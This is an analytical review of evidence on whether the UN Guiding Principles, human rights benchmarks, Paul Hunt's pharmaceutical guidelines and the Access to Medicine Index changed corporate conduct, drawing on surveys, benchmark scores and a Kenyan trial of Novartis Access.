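Of the companies that answered the question, 71% reported doing some form of human rights due diligence. But about half of the respondents worked in corporate responsibility or sustainability, so they were describing their own department's work, and companies with nothing to report had little reason to answer. If none of the 159 companies that skipped the question did any due diligence, the share would drop from 71% to 37%. The true figure for the 334 companies surveyed probably lies somewhere between. The figure for European companies in general could well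 be lower than either, since two-thirds of the companies surveyed had at least 1,000 employees, and small firms were rare in the sample and did less.

Most of the companies that carried out due diligence looked only at direct suppliers, and only about 16% of respondents covered the whole value chain, from raw materials to the final customer. This is a serious limit because a clothing brand's worst risks may lie in the cotton fields and spinning mills that supply its suppliers. Many companies seem not to know who these indirect suppliers are. The median estimate was 1,800 direct suppliers but only 1,200 suppliers in the entire upstream supply chain, which is impossible because the second figure includes the first. Some respondents may have misread the question or typed in a placeholder, but even so, the answers do not suggest that companies had mapped their supply chains.

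Companies most often used contract clauses, codes of conduct and audits, and were least likely to divest. A contract clause costs the buyer almost nothing and passes the work to the supplier, while leaving a supplier disrupts the buyer's own business. Of the 124 companies that estimated their yearly due diligence costs, half put the total below about €94,000, although the median turnover in the survey was €5.55 billion. These are rough guesses, and some of the very low ones look like placeholders, but they suggest that due diligence was a job for one or two people at many companies.

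When Smit and colleagues asked businesses why they carry out due diligence, 66% of those that answered chose reputational risk, 51% chose investors' demands and 47% chose consumers' demands. Only 20% chose the risk of being sued by the people affected. These answers fit Ruggie's argument about social pressure. They also fit the view that companies use their policies as cover, because a company worried mainly about its reputation can stop once it looks responsible.

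An interview from the same study gives some evidence of what companies would have done without the principles. A manager at a multinational garment company said that it had been building expertise in human rights due diligence for almost two decades, starting before the principles came out. Since 2011 it had been checking its existing processes against them. The principles may also have given the company a reason to extend this work from suppliers to its own shops and warehouses. Researchers who asked only whether the company does due diligence today would attribute all of it to the principles.

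### What companies publish

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark offers a longer record and does not depend on companies volunteering. Since 2017 it has scored some of the world's largest companies on how well they follow the UN Guiding Principles, in industries with high risks to people: farming and food, clothing, mining and oil, electronics and, from 2020, cars. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that publishes free company rankings, runs the benchmark. Its researchers draft a scorecard from what each company has made public, and the company can comment and send further evidence before they finalise the score.

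The first results on due diligence were poor. In 2018, 40% of 101 companies scored zero on every due diligence indicator. The share was 49% in 2019, when the Benchmark covered roughly twice as many companies, and 46% in 2020, when it covered 229.

| Year | Companies | Basis | Result on due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 101 | Public documents | 40% scored zero |
| 2019 | About 200 | Public documents | 49% scored zero |
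| 2019 (Smit and colleagues) | 175 | Companies' own answers | 7% did none of any kind |
| 2020 | 229 | Public documents | 46% scored zero |

The two 2019 figures show how much the result depends on the method. The samples differ, and a company that checks its factories for fire safety could answer "yes" in the survey and still score nothing in the Benchmark. The Benchmark also misses unpublished work, and may reward a company for describing work that it does badly. The survey could instead count work that companies didn't do, since nobody checked the answers.

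The sample changed between 2018 and 2020, and newly added companies tended to score low, so the rise over that period does not show that companies got worse. Muchlinski notes that carmakers, added in 2020, had an average total score of 12%, the lowest of any industry up to then. A fair test of whether companies changed has to follow the same ones over time.

*The state of play on business and human rights* (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2024) compared each company's first score with its latest, using benchmark editions from 2018 to 2023. It excluded the 2017 data because the method had changed too much, and it used only the 96 scoring elements that had stayed comparable. Scores rose for 64% of companies and stayed the same or fell for 36%. About a third improved by less than 10 percentage points, and only 9% by more than 20.

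| Area | Requirements met at latest assessment | Change since first assessment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 38% | +6 |
| Board-level accountability | 21% | +7 |
| Management systems | 30% | +7 |
| Complaints and remedy | 28% | +6 |
| Human rights due diligence | 25% | +4 |
| Practices to prevent harm, especially in supply chains | 15% | +4 |

If the norms view is right, practice should catch up with policy after a delay, and this table allows a rough test of that. At their first assessment, companies met about 32% of the requirements on policy and 11% of those on practices to prevent harm, a gap of 21 points. At the latest assessment, practice had improved, but the gap was 23 points. Rounding could account for the 2-point difference, and five years may be too short for a large company to change how it buys. Still, the first comparable scores came seven years after the UN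 endorsed the principles, and a delay that long is harder to explain by the time managers need to learn.

Progress on the individual requirements suggests that cost matters. Two cheap steps became much more common. The share of companies that write human rights into contracts with their business partners rose by 22 points to 61%, and the share that train workers on human rights rose by 23 points to 48%. Only 12% had purchasing practices in line with human rights, such as not pushing a supplier's prices so low that it cannot pay its workers properly, up one point. Only 10% paid a living wage, up 7 points. The club view's compliance inequality would predict this pattern.

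The Alliance draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same data. Companies that improved their management systems also tended to improve elsewhere, and it links 47% of the variation in progress on due diligence, remedy and harm prevention to progress on those systems. If giving a senior manager responsibility for human rights leads to better conduct later, easy steps like this matter more than they appear to. But these scores all come from what the companies publish. A company that hires a good sustainability team will publish more on every subject, which would produce the same correlation even if nothing changed in its factories. Showing that management systems come first would take evidence that they improved in one year and the other scores in a later one.

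The companies the Benchmark has followed longest do not appear to improve fastest. Clothing companies, included from the start, gained only about 4 points on average between their first and latest assessments. Carmakers gained about as much in two years. Electronics companies, first assessed in 2019, gained 7 points by 2022, the same as food companies that joined in 2018. The comparison is loose because these are industry averages and companies within each industry joined at different times. One plausible reason for the newcomers' pace is that a first scorecard shows a company exactly which documents it lacks.

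Contact with the Benchmark seems to matter more than time spent in it. Of the fastest-improving companies, 90% had responded to the researchers' queries at least twice. Engagement may change companies, but part of the link comes from the scoring, because companies that reply can send extra evidence, which can raise their scores. The 90% is also hard to interpret because the Alliance does not give the share of slower-improving companies that replied at least twice.

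The closest thing to a comparison group is the set of companies that investors had not approached through the Investor Alliance for Human Rights. Companies they had approached improved 15% faster. The effect is small. If the companies not approached gained 5 points, the others would gain 5.75. Investors may also have chosen to approach companies that already looked ready to improve. The finding supports Ruggie's view that outside pressure helps, but both groups had the UN Guiding Principles, so it doesn't show what effect the Principles themselves had.

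The newest results look much better than those of a few years earlier. In the 2026 edition of the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark*, 80% of companies improved since the last round. Boards reviewed human rights strategy at 75% of companies, up from 47%. Carmakers gained 16 points but were still the lowest-scoring industry at 44%, while mining and oil companies met 64% of requirements.

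Some of the rise probably comes from changes in the scoring. In October 2024 the Alliance published a simpler system and aligned its indicators across industries. The 2026 edition covers only about 100 companies and scores five areas, whereas the Alliance had earlier listed seven. It no longer gives a separate score for practices to prevent harm, the area in which companies had done worst. The 2026 totals therefore cannot be compared with the older ones to measure how much companies changed.

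The new edition still shows a gap between easy and demanding steps. Human rights terms now appear in the supplier contracts of 87% of companies, but only 39% commit to responsible purchasing, and only 24% publish the names and locations of their significant suppliers. The Alliance points out that many suppliers must meet a buyer's standard while the buyer pays them late, or pays too little for them to afford it. The contract clause might leave workers worse off if the supplier responds by hiding the problem.

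The ten leading companies in the table average 89 out of 100 on due diligence and 58 on policy commitments, which complicates the claim that companies write policies and stop there. Puma, for example, scores 95 on due diligence and 33 on policy, and the mining company Newmont scores 85 and 25.

These companies score lower on their written commitments than on due diligence, but the due diligence score also depends on what a company publishes about its process. Any remaining gap at Puma or Newmont would be between the process they describe and what happens at the factory or the mine, and the Benchmark's researchers do not visit factories or mines.

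These leaders are not typical of companies in general. In January 2026 the World Benchmarking Alliance reported that, of 2,000 of the world's most influential companies, fewer than 10% assessed human rights risks in their supply chains and under 5% paid a living wage. The lower figures for this wider group do not prove that the Benchmark improved the companies in it, because it picks large firms in industries where campaigners were already active. In *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (2026), the Business and Human Rights Centre examined American companies' results in three of this year's rankings. It still found a "concerning gap between policy and practice" and warned that companies might now retreat from what they had already done.

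### Outcomes

Due diligence is meant to reduce harm, but there is little evidence on whether it does. The working group told the United Nations in 2021 that there were still no clear data on companies' human rights performance. It cited a review of eight sustainability rankings and about 400 companies' disclosures, which found that the vast majority of companies tracked their activities rather than the results. A company might report that it had trained 10,000 workers without knowing whether fewer of them were losing wages or being injured. The group also said the Benchmark's methods were not designed to measure actual performance.

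According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2022 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark shows some progress* (2022), under 5% of companies in the 2022 edition involved affected people when they addressed risks and harm. Principle 20 asks companies to use feedback from these people, who are best placed to notice any results.

Comparing companies' policies with recorded allegations of abuse is an unreliable way to tell whether better policies reduce abuse. The working group called allegation counts a "deeply insufficient" measure, partly because many victims have no way to complain. Following the UN Guiding Principles can also increase recorded allegations, because a company that follows them should set up a complaints procedure, and a good one brings abuses to light.

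| Invented figures | Abuses that happen | Share that anyone records | Recorded abuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company without a complaints procedure | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Company with a trusted complaints procedure | 60 | 40% | 24 |

The second company harms 40% fewer people but has more than twice as many abuses on record. A researcher who compared the two would conclude that complaints procedures are associated with worse conduct. If one company moved from the first row to the second over time, its recorded abuses would likewise increase even though it was harming fewer people.

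Companies can also reduce the number of recorded complaints by frightening people out of making them, so a clean record may be a result of intimidation. The working group reported 339 lawsuits since 2015, brought by about 120 companies, that aimed to silence critics. It also reported more than 2,883 attacks on human rights defenders between 2015 and 2020. The number rose every year, but the rise could reflect more attacks, better recording or both.

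It is also hard to tell whether policies affect conduct or conduct prompts policies. Nike and Shell wrote their policies after scandals, so a database would show both with strong policies and terrible histories. Following each company over time helps if researchers count only abuses that happened after the policy, not older ones that surfaced later. It also helps to count harms that are recorded regardless of what the company does, such as workplace deaths in a country with a reliable register, but few of the countries with the highest risks have one.

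### What would settle the question

Neither the Commission's survey nor the Benchmark compares companies that took up the UN Guiding Principles with similar companies that did not. A clean comparison may be impossible, because the UN endorsed the principles for every company on the same day.

Researchers could test whether human rights due diligence works when a company does it properly. Suppose a clothing brand buys from 400 factories, can afford to introduce full due diligence in only 200 this year, and picks those 200 at random. Independent interviewers talk to workers from all 400, away from the factory, before the programme starts and again two years later, asking the same questions about unpaid overtime, injuries and threats. If the share of workers with unpaid overtime falls from 40% to 30% in factories with the programme and from 40% to 36% in the others, due diligence accounts for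 about 6 points of the drop. Random choice keeps the brand from picking factories that were already likely to improve, and independent interviews avoid relying on the brand's own reports. The main obstacle is probably that the brand would have to accept results that might embarrass it.

The second question is whether the UN Guiding Principles led companies to do due diligence that they would otherwise have skipped. The best way to study this is to use differences in how the principles reached companies. Some learned of them through a lender's conditions, others through the Benchmark, and others hardly at all. Because old annual reports survive, researchers could apply the Benchmark's rules to reports from before 2011 onward, scoring both companies that later entered the Benchmark and similar ones that never did. They could then check whether the two groups' scores followed similar trends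 before the first scorecards arrived and diverged afterwards.

That would still measure what companies publish. To measure conduct, researchers could compare mines or dams whose lenders adopted the principles' language with similar projects whose lenders did not, using injury records or surveys of nearby villages. Developers with something to hide might choose less demanding lenders, so researchers would need cases where the lender changed its rules after the developer had chosen it.

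## Did guidelines and company pledges get medicines to more people?

Access to medicines is easier to measure than factory conditions. Researchers can check whether a clinic stocks a drug, record its price, and visit patients to see whether they have it at home. There is therefore more evidence on outcomes for drug companies than for the UN Guiding Principles, including a randomised trial of one company's programme and a very large fall in the price of HIV drugs. But the main evidence on Paul Hunt's 2008 guidelines is how companies responded to them.

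### What the 2008 guidelines ask for

While Hunt was the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to health, from 2002 to 2008, ministers and officials repeatedly told him that some drug companies made it harder for them to get medicines to their people. They complained of high prices, neglect of diseases that mainly affect poor countries, improper promotion and badly run clinical trials.

Hunt and Mary Robinson, the former UN human rights chief, first proposed a joint project in which human rights experts and company representatives would spend two years working out what could fairly be asked of the industry. Experts chosen by consensus would then spend three years evaluating companies against the result and publish their findings. Novartis and Novo Nordisk accepted, but most of the companies involved refused, and Hunt and Robinson gave up the plan. Hunt then drafted guidelines himself. He published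 the draft in September 2007 and twice extended the deadline for comments. He asked some companies to meet him about it, but only Novo Nordisk agreed. A few others sent written comments.

The final text has 47 guidelines, and many are much more specific than anything in the UN Guiding Principles. Under them, a company should look for ways to make its medicines affordable to as many people as possible, including by charging less in poorer countries and charging poorer people less within the same country. This applies to all its medicines, including those for heart disease and diabetes. The company should disclose as much as it can about its prices and discounts. It should also publish the quantity and value of the drugs it donates, any tax benefit from donating them and, where possible, the number of patients treated.

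The most demanding guidelines concern patents, which give a company the sole right to make a drug for a limited period. Under a voluntary licence, the patent holder lets another manufacturer make a generic copy, usually in return for a royalty. Under a compulsory licence, a government allows this without the patent holder's consent, as the World Trade Organization's patent agreement (TRIPS) permits. Hunt asked companies to grant voluntary licences in low- and middle-income countries for all their medicines and to publish the terms. He wanted the licences to be non-exclusive, because an exclusive one may only replace the company's monopoly with a local firm's. He also asked companies not to lobby for patent rules stricter than TRIPS, and not to patent trivial changes to old drugs in these countries.

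Under the guidelines, a company should disclose every lobbying position it takes that could affect access to medicines. Each year it should also publish how much it gives to politicians, patient groups, academics and others to influence policy. The same rules apply to trade associations, since a company could otherwise avoid disclosure by lobbying through one. A company should also have a public access policy with numerical targets, a board accountable for the policy, and an independent body to monitor it. Companies could meet the guidelines on policies and boards at little cost, but licensing every medicine or charging poor patients less could reduce their sales.

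### The mission to GSK

In June 2008 Hunt spent two days at the London headquarters of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), one of the world's largest drug companies, and later held many conference calls with its managers. He chose GSK for its reputation as a leader in corporate responsibility. It also came first in the Index that year, so his findings describe one of the industry's better performers.

Hunt (2009), in *Report on Mission to GlaxoSmithKline*, argued that a company with a patent on a life-saving drug owes it to society, in return for its monopoly, to do whatever it reasonably can, while staying viable, to get the drug quickly to everyone who needs it. He judged GSK mostly on its official policies. He did not visit its country offices or check whether they followed these policies, and he warned that headquarters may take more progressive positions than country offices are willing to follow.

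He praised GSK for selling its HIV and malaria drugs at not-for-profit prices in more than 80 countries and for cutting the prices of a range of HIV drugs by an average of 21% in February 2008. He also praised it for granting eight voluntary licences for its HIV drugs in Africa, researching diseases that most companies ignored, and hiring an outside firm to check the access chapter of its 2007 corporate responsibility report.

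Hunt also found conduct that the guidelines warn against. GSK's cervical cancer vaccine, Cervarix, cost about $300 in rich and poor countries alike, although most deaths from the disease occur in poor ones. GSK reserved the right to encourage countries to adopt patent rules stricter than TRIPS, and its Philippine branch had lobbied against a bill to make medicines cheaper. Hunt thought the company granted too few licences. Managers told him they did not trust other manufacturers to keep to the terms, and he accepted that nobody could blame GSK for refusing a licence that would probably lead to a court case. He criticised GSK for not having its 2008 report checked as the previous one had been. Above all, no independent body assessed whether GSK was doing what it reasonably could for patients.

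Companies have a serious objection to charging poor countries less, since the cheap drugs may end up in richer ones. A dose of GSK's HIV drug Combivir sold for about £3.80 in European pharmacies and £0.40 in Africa, and some tablets meant for Africa had turned up in Europe. Some richer governments also tried to use the low prices as benchmarks for their own purchases. Hunt did not know how common either problem was and recommended research to find out.

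GSK replied that the right to health is not well defined for companies. According to PLOS's *Daily Click*, it also said that international legal norms did not require its research programmes or its discounts. The Lancet's editorial *Right-to-health responsibilities of pharmaceutical companies* (2009) commended GSK for submitting to the review but rejected its first argument, because Hunt's two reports had set out the responsibilities with reasonable precision. PLoS Medicine's *Drug Companies Should Be Held More Accountable for Their Human Rights Responsibilities* (2010) reports that other companies also argued that the guidelines did not define their role adequately.

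This position affects patients because a company can end a scheme it has no duty to provide. GSK's 2007 report described a scheme, Tearing down the barriers, which tested ways to sell to poorer groups in middle-income countries. The scheme was missing from the 2008 report, although Hunt believed the pilots were continuing. If GSK had accepted a duty to these patients, it would at least have had to explain what had happened to the scheme.

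GSK changed some of its practices around the time of the mission. In February 2009 it announced lower prices for the least developed countries and a pool of patents for other researchers working on neglected diseases. ISHN's *GlaxoSmithKline publishes 2009 corporate social responsibility report* puts the average price cut on patented medicines in those countries at 45%. GSK also promised to spend 20% of its profits from medicines there on local health care. The first projects GSK listed were modest for a company with yearly operating profits of over £7 billion. One was £300,000 over three years for nurse-run clinics in Rwanda. In *MSF response to GSK patent pool proposal*, Childs (2009) welcomed the pool on behalf of Médecins Sans Frontières as a first step, but pointed out that HIV is a neglected disease too.

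Hunt's visit may have helped bring about these changes. But GSK had also appointed a new chief executive in mid-2008, and campaigners such as Oxfam had been pressing the company for years. GSK announced the changes three months before Hunt's report came out, and afterwards it still denied that it had a duty to anyone to make them.

### Whether companies complied

Hunt and Khosla (2010), in *Are Drug Companies Living Up to Their Human Rights Responsibilities?*, concluded that companies were not complying with those responsibilities. They thought several failings were common in the industry: too little difference between prices for rich and poor, too little research on some neglected diseases, incomplete disclosure of money given to political candidates, inappropriate promotion and problematic clinical trials. They also recognised that many companies made an indispensable contribution to access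 to medicines. They proposed that campaign groups appoint a panel of respected figures to monitor companies if governments and companies would not set up an independent monitor.

Hunt wrote the standard he judged companies by, and he and Khosla present their verdict as an impression drawn from the Index and reports by Oxfam, the World Health Organization and others. They had no count of how many companies met each guideline. The verdict also does not show whether the guidelines had any effect, because companies could have improved a great deal since 2008 and still fallen short in 2010.

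We do not know how many companies changed their practices because of Hunt's 47 guidelines. Measuring this would require scoring the same companies against the guidelines before and after 2008, which none of the audits available in 2010 did. Hunt told PLoS Medicine that none of them even framed its indicators in terms of human rights. Later work addressed other questions. *Respecting the right to access to medicines* (2013) compared the guidelines with Ruggie's framework and called the framework's implications for access to medicines unclear. For *Evaluating the corporate social responsibility agenda for high-cost novel therapies* (2025), Wong, Saeed and colleagues reviewed 78 documents and interviewed ten people from the industry, campaign groups and elsewhere. They found that the industry has consistently rejected a binding human rights duty to run access programmes. Some interviewees called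 the programmes "mostly window dressing", while another thought they mattered for public relations and staff morale.

### A randomised test in Kenya

Company pledges are easier to test than the guidelines because a pledge usually names a drug, a price and a country. In 2015 Novartis launched Novartis Access, which offered a set of medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma at a wholesale price of $1 per treatment per month. Kenya was the first country to receive it. *Effect of Novartis Access on availability and price of non-communicable disease medicines* (Rockers, Laing and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomised trial of an access programme led by a drug company. Sandoz, a Novartis subsidiary, funded the trial but had no role in its design or analysis.

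The researchers chose eight counties that did not border one another and randomly assigned four to the programme. Public and non-profit clinics and hospitals in those four could buy the Novartis Access medicines from a large non-profit supplier, while those in the other four could buy only other versions of the same drugs. Before the programme began and again 15 months later, researchers made unannounced visits to check which medicines were in stock and what they cost. They also visited patients with a diagnosis and a prescription to see whether those patients had medicine for their condition at home. They counted every brand of each drug because patients need the drug regardless of who makes it.

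| Facilities and patients still in the study at the end | Comparison counties, before → after | Programme counties, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities with amlodipine (blood pressure) | 26% → 31% | 28% → 48% |
| Facilities with metformin (diabetes) | 50% → 52% | 75% → 81% |
| Average share of the 14 medicines in stock | 14% → 20% | 19% → 27% |
| Patients with medicine at home | 68% → 78% | 65% → 74% |

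The programme did not make patients more likely to have medicine at home. The share who did rose by 9 points in the programme counties and by about 11 points in the comparison counties, so a study of the programme counties alone might have credited Novartis with the rise. Prices did not fall either. Facilities in both groups charged about 2.8 times an international reference price, and after adjustment this ratio was 0.48 higher in the programme counties, with a confidence interval from −0.92 to 1.88. The average share of the 14 medicines in stock rose by an estimated 5 points, which could have been chance.

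Rockers and colleagues found statistically significant gains in availability for two drugs, amlodipine and metformin. The amlodipine gain looks more solid. Availability rose 15 percentage points more in programme counties than elsewhere, and Novartis Access packs had reached about 12% of facilities there. The metformin result is doubtful. The researchers' adjusted model gives a gain of 17 points, but the simple difference-in-differences is only 4, and the Novartis version was in just 3–5% of facilities. The trial also tested five drugs separately, which raises the odds that at least one would appear to improve by chance. The strictest common correction for this requires a p-value below 0.01, and neither drug meets that threshold (0.031 for amlodipine and 0.011 for metformin).

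The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit to patients. The researchers enrolled 639 households instead of the planned 800, and patients within a county were more alike than expected, which further reduced the trial's power. The confidence interval for the share of patients with medicine at home runs from roughly 62% to 85%, compared with 78% in the comparison counties.

Fifteen months was also a short time to test this programme. The first Novartis Access packs reached clinics in December 2016, and two of the medicines still lacked regulatory approval when the trial ended. Fewer than 5% of the staff interviewed had heard of the programme from anyone but the researchers. A second year could not have shown how the original design would perform with more time, because Novartis was going to change the programme.

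Other problems would have persisted. Most patients regularly bought their medicines from private shops, which could not sell the Novartis Access packs. Many people with high blood pressure took nifedipine, which Novartis had left out of the programme. Five of the medicines it included were not on Kenya's national list of essential medicines, which guides what counties buy. For some of the drugs, $1 a month was well above the international reference price. The offer did not fit the way most of these patients got their medicines, but Novartis did make and deliver it, so this was not simply decoupling of policy from practice.

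Another project in western Kenya suggests what a better fit could achieve. *Availability of essential medicines for non-communicable diseases*, a 2025 review, describes pharmacies that started with donated or purchased stock, sold it at a small markup and used the income to buy more. The health ministry and local leaders helped to run them. The availability of eight heart and circulation medicines rose from under 30% to 90% or more. The Novartis trial shows that before-and-after figures like these can mislead. But in that trial's comparison counties, the average share of medicines in stock rose by only 6 percentage points, so a general improvement is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 60.

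Few of these programmes are checked as carefully as the one in the trial. In 2016 Rockers and colleagues found published evaluations for only seven of 120 programmes led by drug companies. They rated none of the evaluations as high quality and three as moderate. In *Seeking truer measures of success* (2021), Ramirez, Gajeelee and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data on prices and household use, and to companies' weak incentives to collect it. They also report that 48% of the 120 programmes involved donations and 44% involved price cuts, and warn that bulk donations can do long-term harm by reducing competition. Companies that say their programmes reach millions of patients may be right, but for most programmes nobody outside the company has published a test of such claims.

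### Why HIV drugs became cheap

*Access to hepatitis C medicines* (Edwards, Coppens and colleagues, 2015) reports that the average price of a year of standard first treatment for an adult with HIV fell 82%, from $414 in 2003 to $74 in 2008. At the lower price, the same budget treats more than five times as many people. Campaigners, generic manufacturers and the patent-holding companies all helped bring the price down.

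GSK began offering preferential prices for HIV drugs in 1997 and cut them several times, but company discounts cannot explain the lowest prices. Hunt found that generic manufacturers had in most cases gone below the not-for-profit prices of the companies that invented the drugs, which a manufacturer with lower costs can do. In 2008 GSK charged its poorest customers 54 cents a day, or about $197 a year, for Combivir, which contains only two of the three drugs usually taken together. The average price of a full first treatment that year was $74, though the comparison is rough because that average includes treatments built on other drugs.

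Activists made it easier for generic manufacturers to sell their drugs. In 1998, drug companies including GSK's predecessors sued the South African government over a law that allowed it to import cheaper medicines. After worldwide protest, all 39 companies dropped the case. Shortly afterwards, according to Hunt, HIV drug prices in South Africa fell from 1,000 rand to under 100. In 2006, after demonstrations at its offices in Thailand and India, GSK abandoned its patent applications for Combivir wherever it had made them. This change in practice directly affected competitors, and GSK made it because of protests, two years before Hunt published his guidelines.

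Voluntary licences also brought in generic manufacturers. GSK granted its first for HIV drugs in October 2001, to the South African company Aspen Pharmacare, a few months after the lawsuit collapsed. By 2008 its licensees were supplying over 250 million tablets a year. At two tablets a day, that would be enough for about 340,000 people.

Without the licences, GSK might have enforced its patents, and most of those patients might have gone without the drugs or paid more. If governments would otherwise have issued compulsory licences, the voluntary ones mainly saved time and reduced legal risk. The companies made their offers under pressure from campaigners and generic rivals, so the effects of pressure, competition and licensing cannot simply be added up. Edwards and colleagues attribute the fall in prices to competition among generic manufacturers, but they have no comparison group, and larger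 orders probably also made each pill cheaper to produce.

The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, tries to make such licences routine. It negotiates with patent holders and passes the rights to generic manufacturers, so that manufacturers do not have to bargain with each company separately. The Pool cannot have caused the price fall up to 2008, so we have to look for its contribution in newer drugs such as dolutegravir, which belongs to ViiV Healthcare, the HIV company that GSK and Pfizer created. ViiV's licence through the Pool treats public and private markets separately and charges different royalties in different countries. Edwards and colleagues credit this arrangement with bringing in more middle-income countries, which companies often leave out because they can earn more there.

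Gilead's voluntary licences for sofosbuvir, a drug that cures most patients with hepatitis C, fell short in their early years. Gilead charged $84,000 for a course in the United States and $900 in Egypt, while producing one cost between $68 and $136. It licensed the drug to generic manufacturers, but in 2015 one of them was selling it in Nepal for about $900 a course, the same as Gilead's own discounted price. The licences excluded countries with many patients, including Brazil, China, Thailand and Ukraine. Six large companies in the Index were developing hepatitis C drugs, but only Gilead had completed any licences. Edwards and colleagues, who worked for the foundation that runs the Index, expected prices to fall as more manufacturers entered the market.

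Researchers could use difference-in-differences to estimate how a licence affects prices and patient numbers, with the countries it excludes as the comparison group. Selection effects would be a problem, though, because companies tend to exclude the countries where they expect to earn most, and governments there may be more able to bargain or issue compulsory licences.

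## Did the Access to Medicine Index change drug companies?

The Access to Medicine Index has ranked about 20 large drug companies since 2008, awarding points for measures such as licences and discounts for poorer countries. The companies have since adopted most of the access policies that earn points. They have moved much more slowly on prices, registration and licensing. No study has measured whether the ranking brought medicines to more people.

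### From questionnaire to rank

Wim Leereveld, a Dutch entrepreneur with experience in healthcare, founded the Access to Medicine Foundation in 2003. He expected companies to compete for a high ranking because it would make them more attractive to employees, investors and business partners. *Corporate accountability in global health governance?* (Milsom, Dumont-Leblond and McCoy, 2024) takes this account of a "race to the top" from *Ranking, coordination, and global governance* (Quak, Heilbron and Meijer, 2019), an independent study of the Index.

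For the 2022 edition, the Foundation's researchers scored each company from 0 to 5 on 31 indicators. Most of the data came from the companies' answers to a questionnaire, which the researchers checked against supporting documents and public sources, such as regulators' approval records and a database of medicine patents.

One indicator covered "inclusive business models", ways of selling to very poor communities without losing money. A company scored 5 if it had started a new model and expanded an existing one, 4 if it had only expanded one, 3 if it had only started one, and 0 if it had done neither.

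Each indicator also has a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. The total is the weighted average of the scores:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₃₁s₃₁

In the 2022 Index, governance indicators made up 15% of a company's total score, research indicators 30%, and indicators on getting products to patients 55%. Each of the seven governance indicators counted for 2.14%. GSK came first with 4.06 and Johnson & Johnson second with 4.03. Two more points on a single governance indicator would have added 0.043 (2 × 0.0214) to Johnson & Johnson's score, enough to put it first.

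| Indicator in the 2022 edition | Weight | Added to the total by two more points |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing and access strategy for products that patients take themselves | 6.5% | 0.13 |
| Any one governance indicator | 2.14% | 0.043 |
| One-off product donations | 2% | 0.04 |
| Sharing intellectual property | 1.5% | 0.03 |

The Index gives conduct more weight than paperwork, with two points for better pricing worth three times as much as two points on governance. But rewriting the rules for sales bonuses costs far less than cutting prices in dozens of countries, so a company that cared only about its rank would make the cheaper changes first. One-off donations also counted for more than sharing intellectual property, even though generic competition, which such sharing can allow, did much to cut the price of HIV drugs. The Foundation halved the weight on one-off donations in 2024 and dropped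 that indicator in 2026.

### Fast growth in plans, slow movement on prices

Formal commitments have increased greatly. Open Consultants' *Independent Evaluation of the Access to Medicine Foundation* (2024) provides figures on companies with measurable access goals, and the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Our achievements* provides figures on board responsibility and planning frameworks. Milsom and colleagues report figures on pricing and donations, and Health Policy Watch's *Pharmaceutical Industry's Medicine Access Efforts Stall in Poor Nations, Watchdog Finds* reports figures on low-income countries.

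| What the Foundation counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with measurable access goals | 8 (2010) | 20 (2022) |
| Companies with board-level responsibility for access | 11 (2018) | 17 (2024) |
| Companies with a framework for planning access during research | 1 (2018) | 17 (2024) |
| Late-stage drug candidates with an access plan | under 20% (2018) | 69% (2026) |
| Products with an equitable pricing strategy | 33% (2014) | 43% (2018) |
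| Products with an access programme in low-income countries | 35% (2022) | 39% (2024) |
| Donation programmes for neglected tropical diseases | 8 (2010) | 11 (2022) |

In 2024, companies had programmes to make 85% of their products available or affordable in upper-middle-income countries, more than twice the share in low-income countries. The low-income share had grown by two percentage points a year since 2022, and at that pace it would take another 23 years to reach 85%. Most of the pricing strategies that the Access to Medicine Foundation counted in 2018 did not meet its quality criteria.

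Access plans can be limited in scope. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *2026 Access to Medicine Index* (2026) finds that 43% of the plans for non-communicable diseases, such as diabetes and cancer, deal only with registration, mostly in upper-middle-income countries. A company with such a plan might apply for approval in Brazil without committing to anything on the drug's price or supply. Plans for cancer drugs cover an average of five countries, although Roche's cover 12. Companies have access strategies for 74% of cancer products already on the market in lower-middle-income countries, and for 19% in low-income countries.

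Companies are slow to register new medicines. In 2024, according to Health Policy Watch, nearly half of the innovative medicines approved in the previous five years were not registered in any African country. The Access to Medicine Foundation acknowledged in its review of 20 years of the Index that gaps in registration and affordability persist.

Voluntary licensing rose and then fell back. The 2022 edition recorded six new non-exclusive voluntary licences, but the Access to Medicine Foundation reported that licensing had dropped to its pre-Covid-19 level by 2024. Most of the licences since 2021 were for Covid-19 products, so the fall may partly reflect the end of the emergency. Support for compulsory licensing remained rare. In 2022, only four companies backed without reservations the Doha Declaration, a 2001 statement by World Trade Organization members confirming that governments may override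 patents to protect public health.

Jayasree Iyer, the Foundation's chief executive, told Devex in 2024 that "we expected the pace of industry progress to be higher" (*Some progress, but Big Pharma not moving fast enough to deliver access*).

The same 20 companies appear in the 2022, 2024 and 2026 editions of the index. Their average total score fell from 3.08 in 2022 to 2.59 in the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Index ranking* for 2026. Every company except Boehringer Ingelheim scored lower in 2026 than in 2022. Johnson & Johnson dropped from 4.03 to 2.26 and from second place to thirteenth.

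The lower scores probably overstate how much companies got worse, because the Foundation changed the test. In 2024 it tightened some indicators and added new ones. For 2026 it removed indicators on which companies had already done well, which lowers the average even if no company changes. But Milsom and McCoy (2025) point out in *Addendum to Corporate accountability in global health governance?* that in 2024 companies also did worse in areas where the Foundation had not raised its standards, including licensing and research on priority diseases.

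Ranks are also hard to interpret. *Sustained Health Equity Progress Lifts Boehringer To Rank*, a Boehringer press release carried by 3BL Media, advertises the company's climb from 13th in 2022 to 6th in 2026. Boehringer's score rose only from 2.93 to 3.11, which would have placed it 11th in 2022. Most of the climb came from other companies' lower scores.

The ranking is also fairly stable at the top. GSK came first in all eight editions up to 2022, and Novartis has led since. The ranking had little chance to influence GSK before its first win, so at least one company was already ahead of its peers when the ranking began.

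### What companies credit to the ranking

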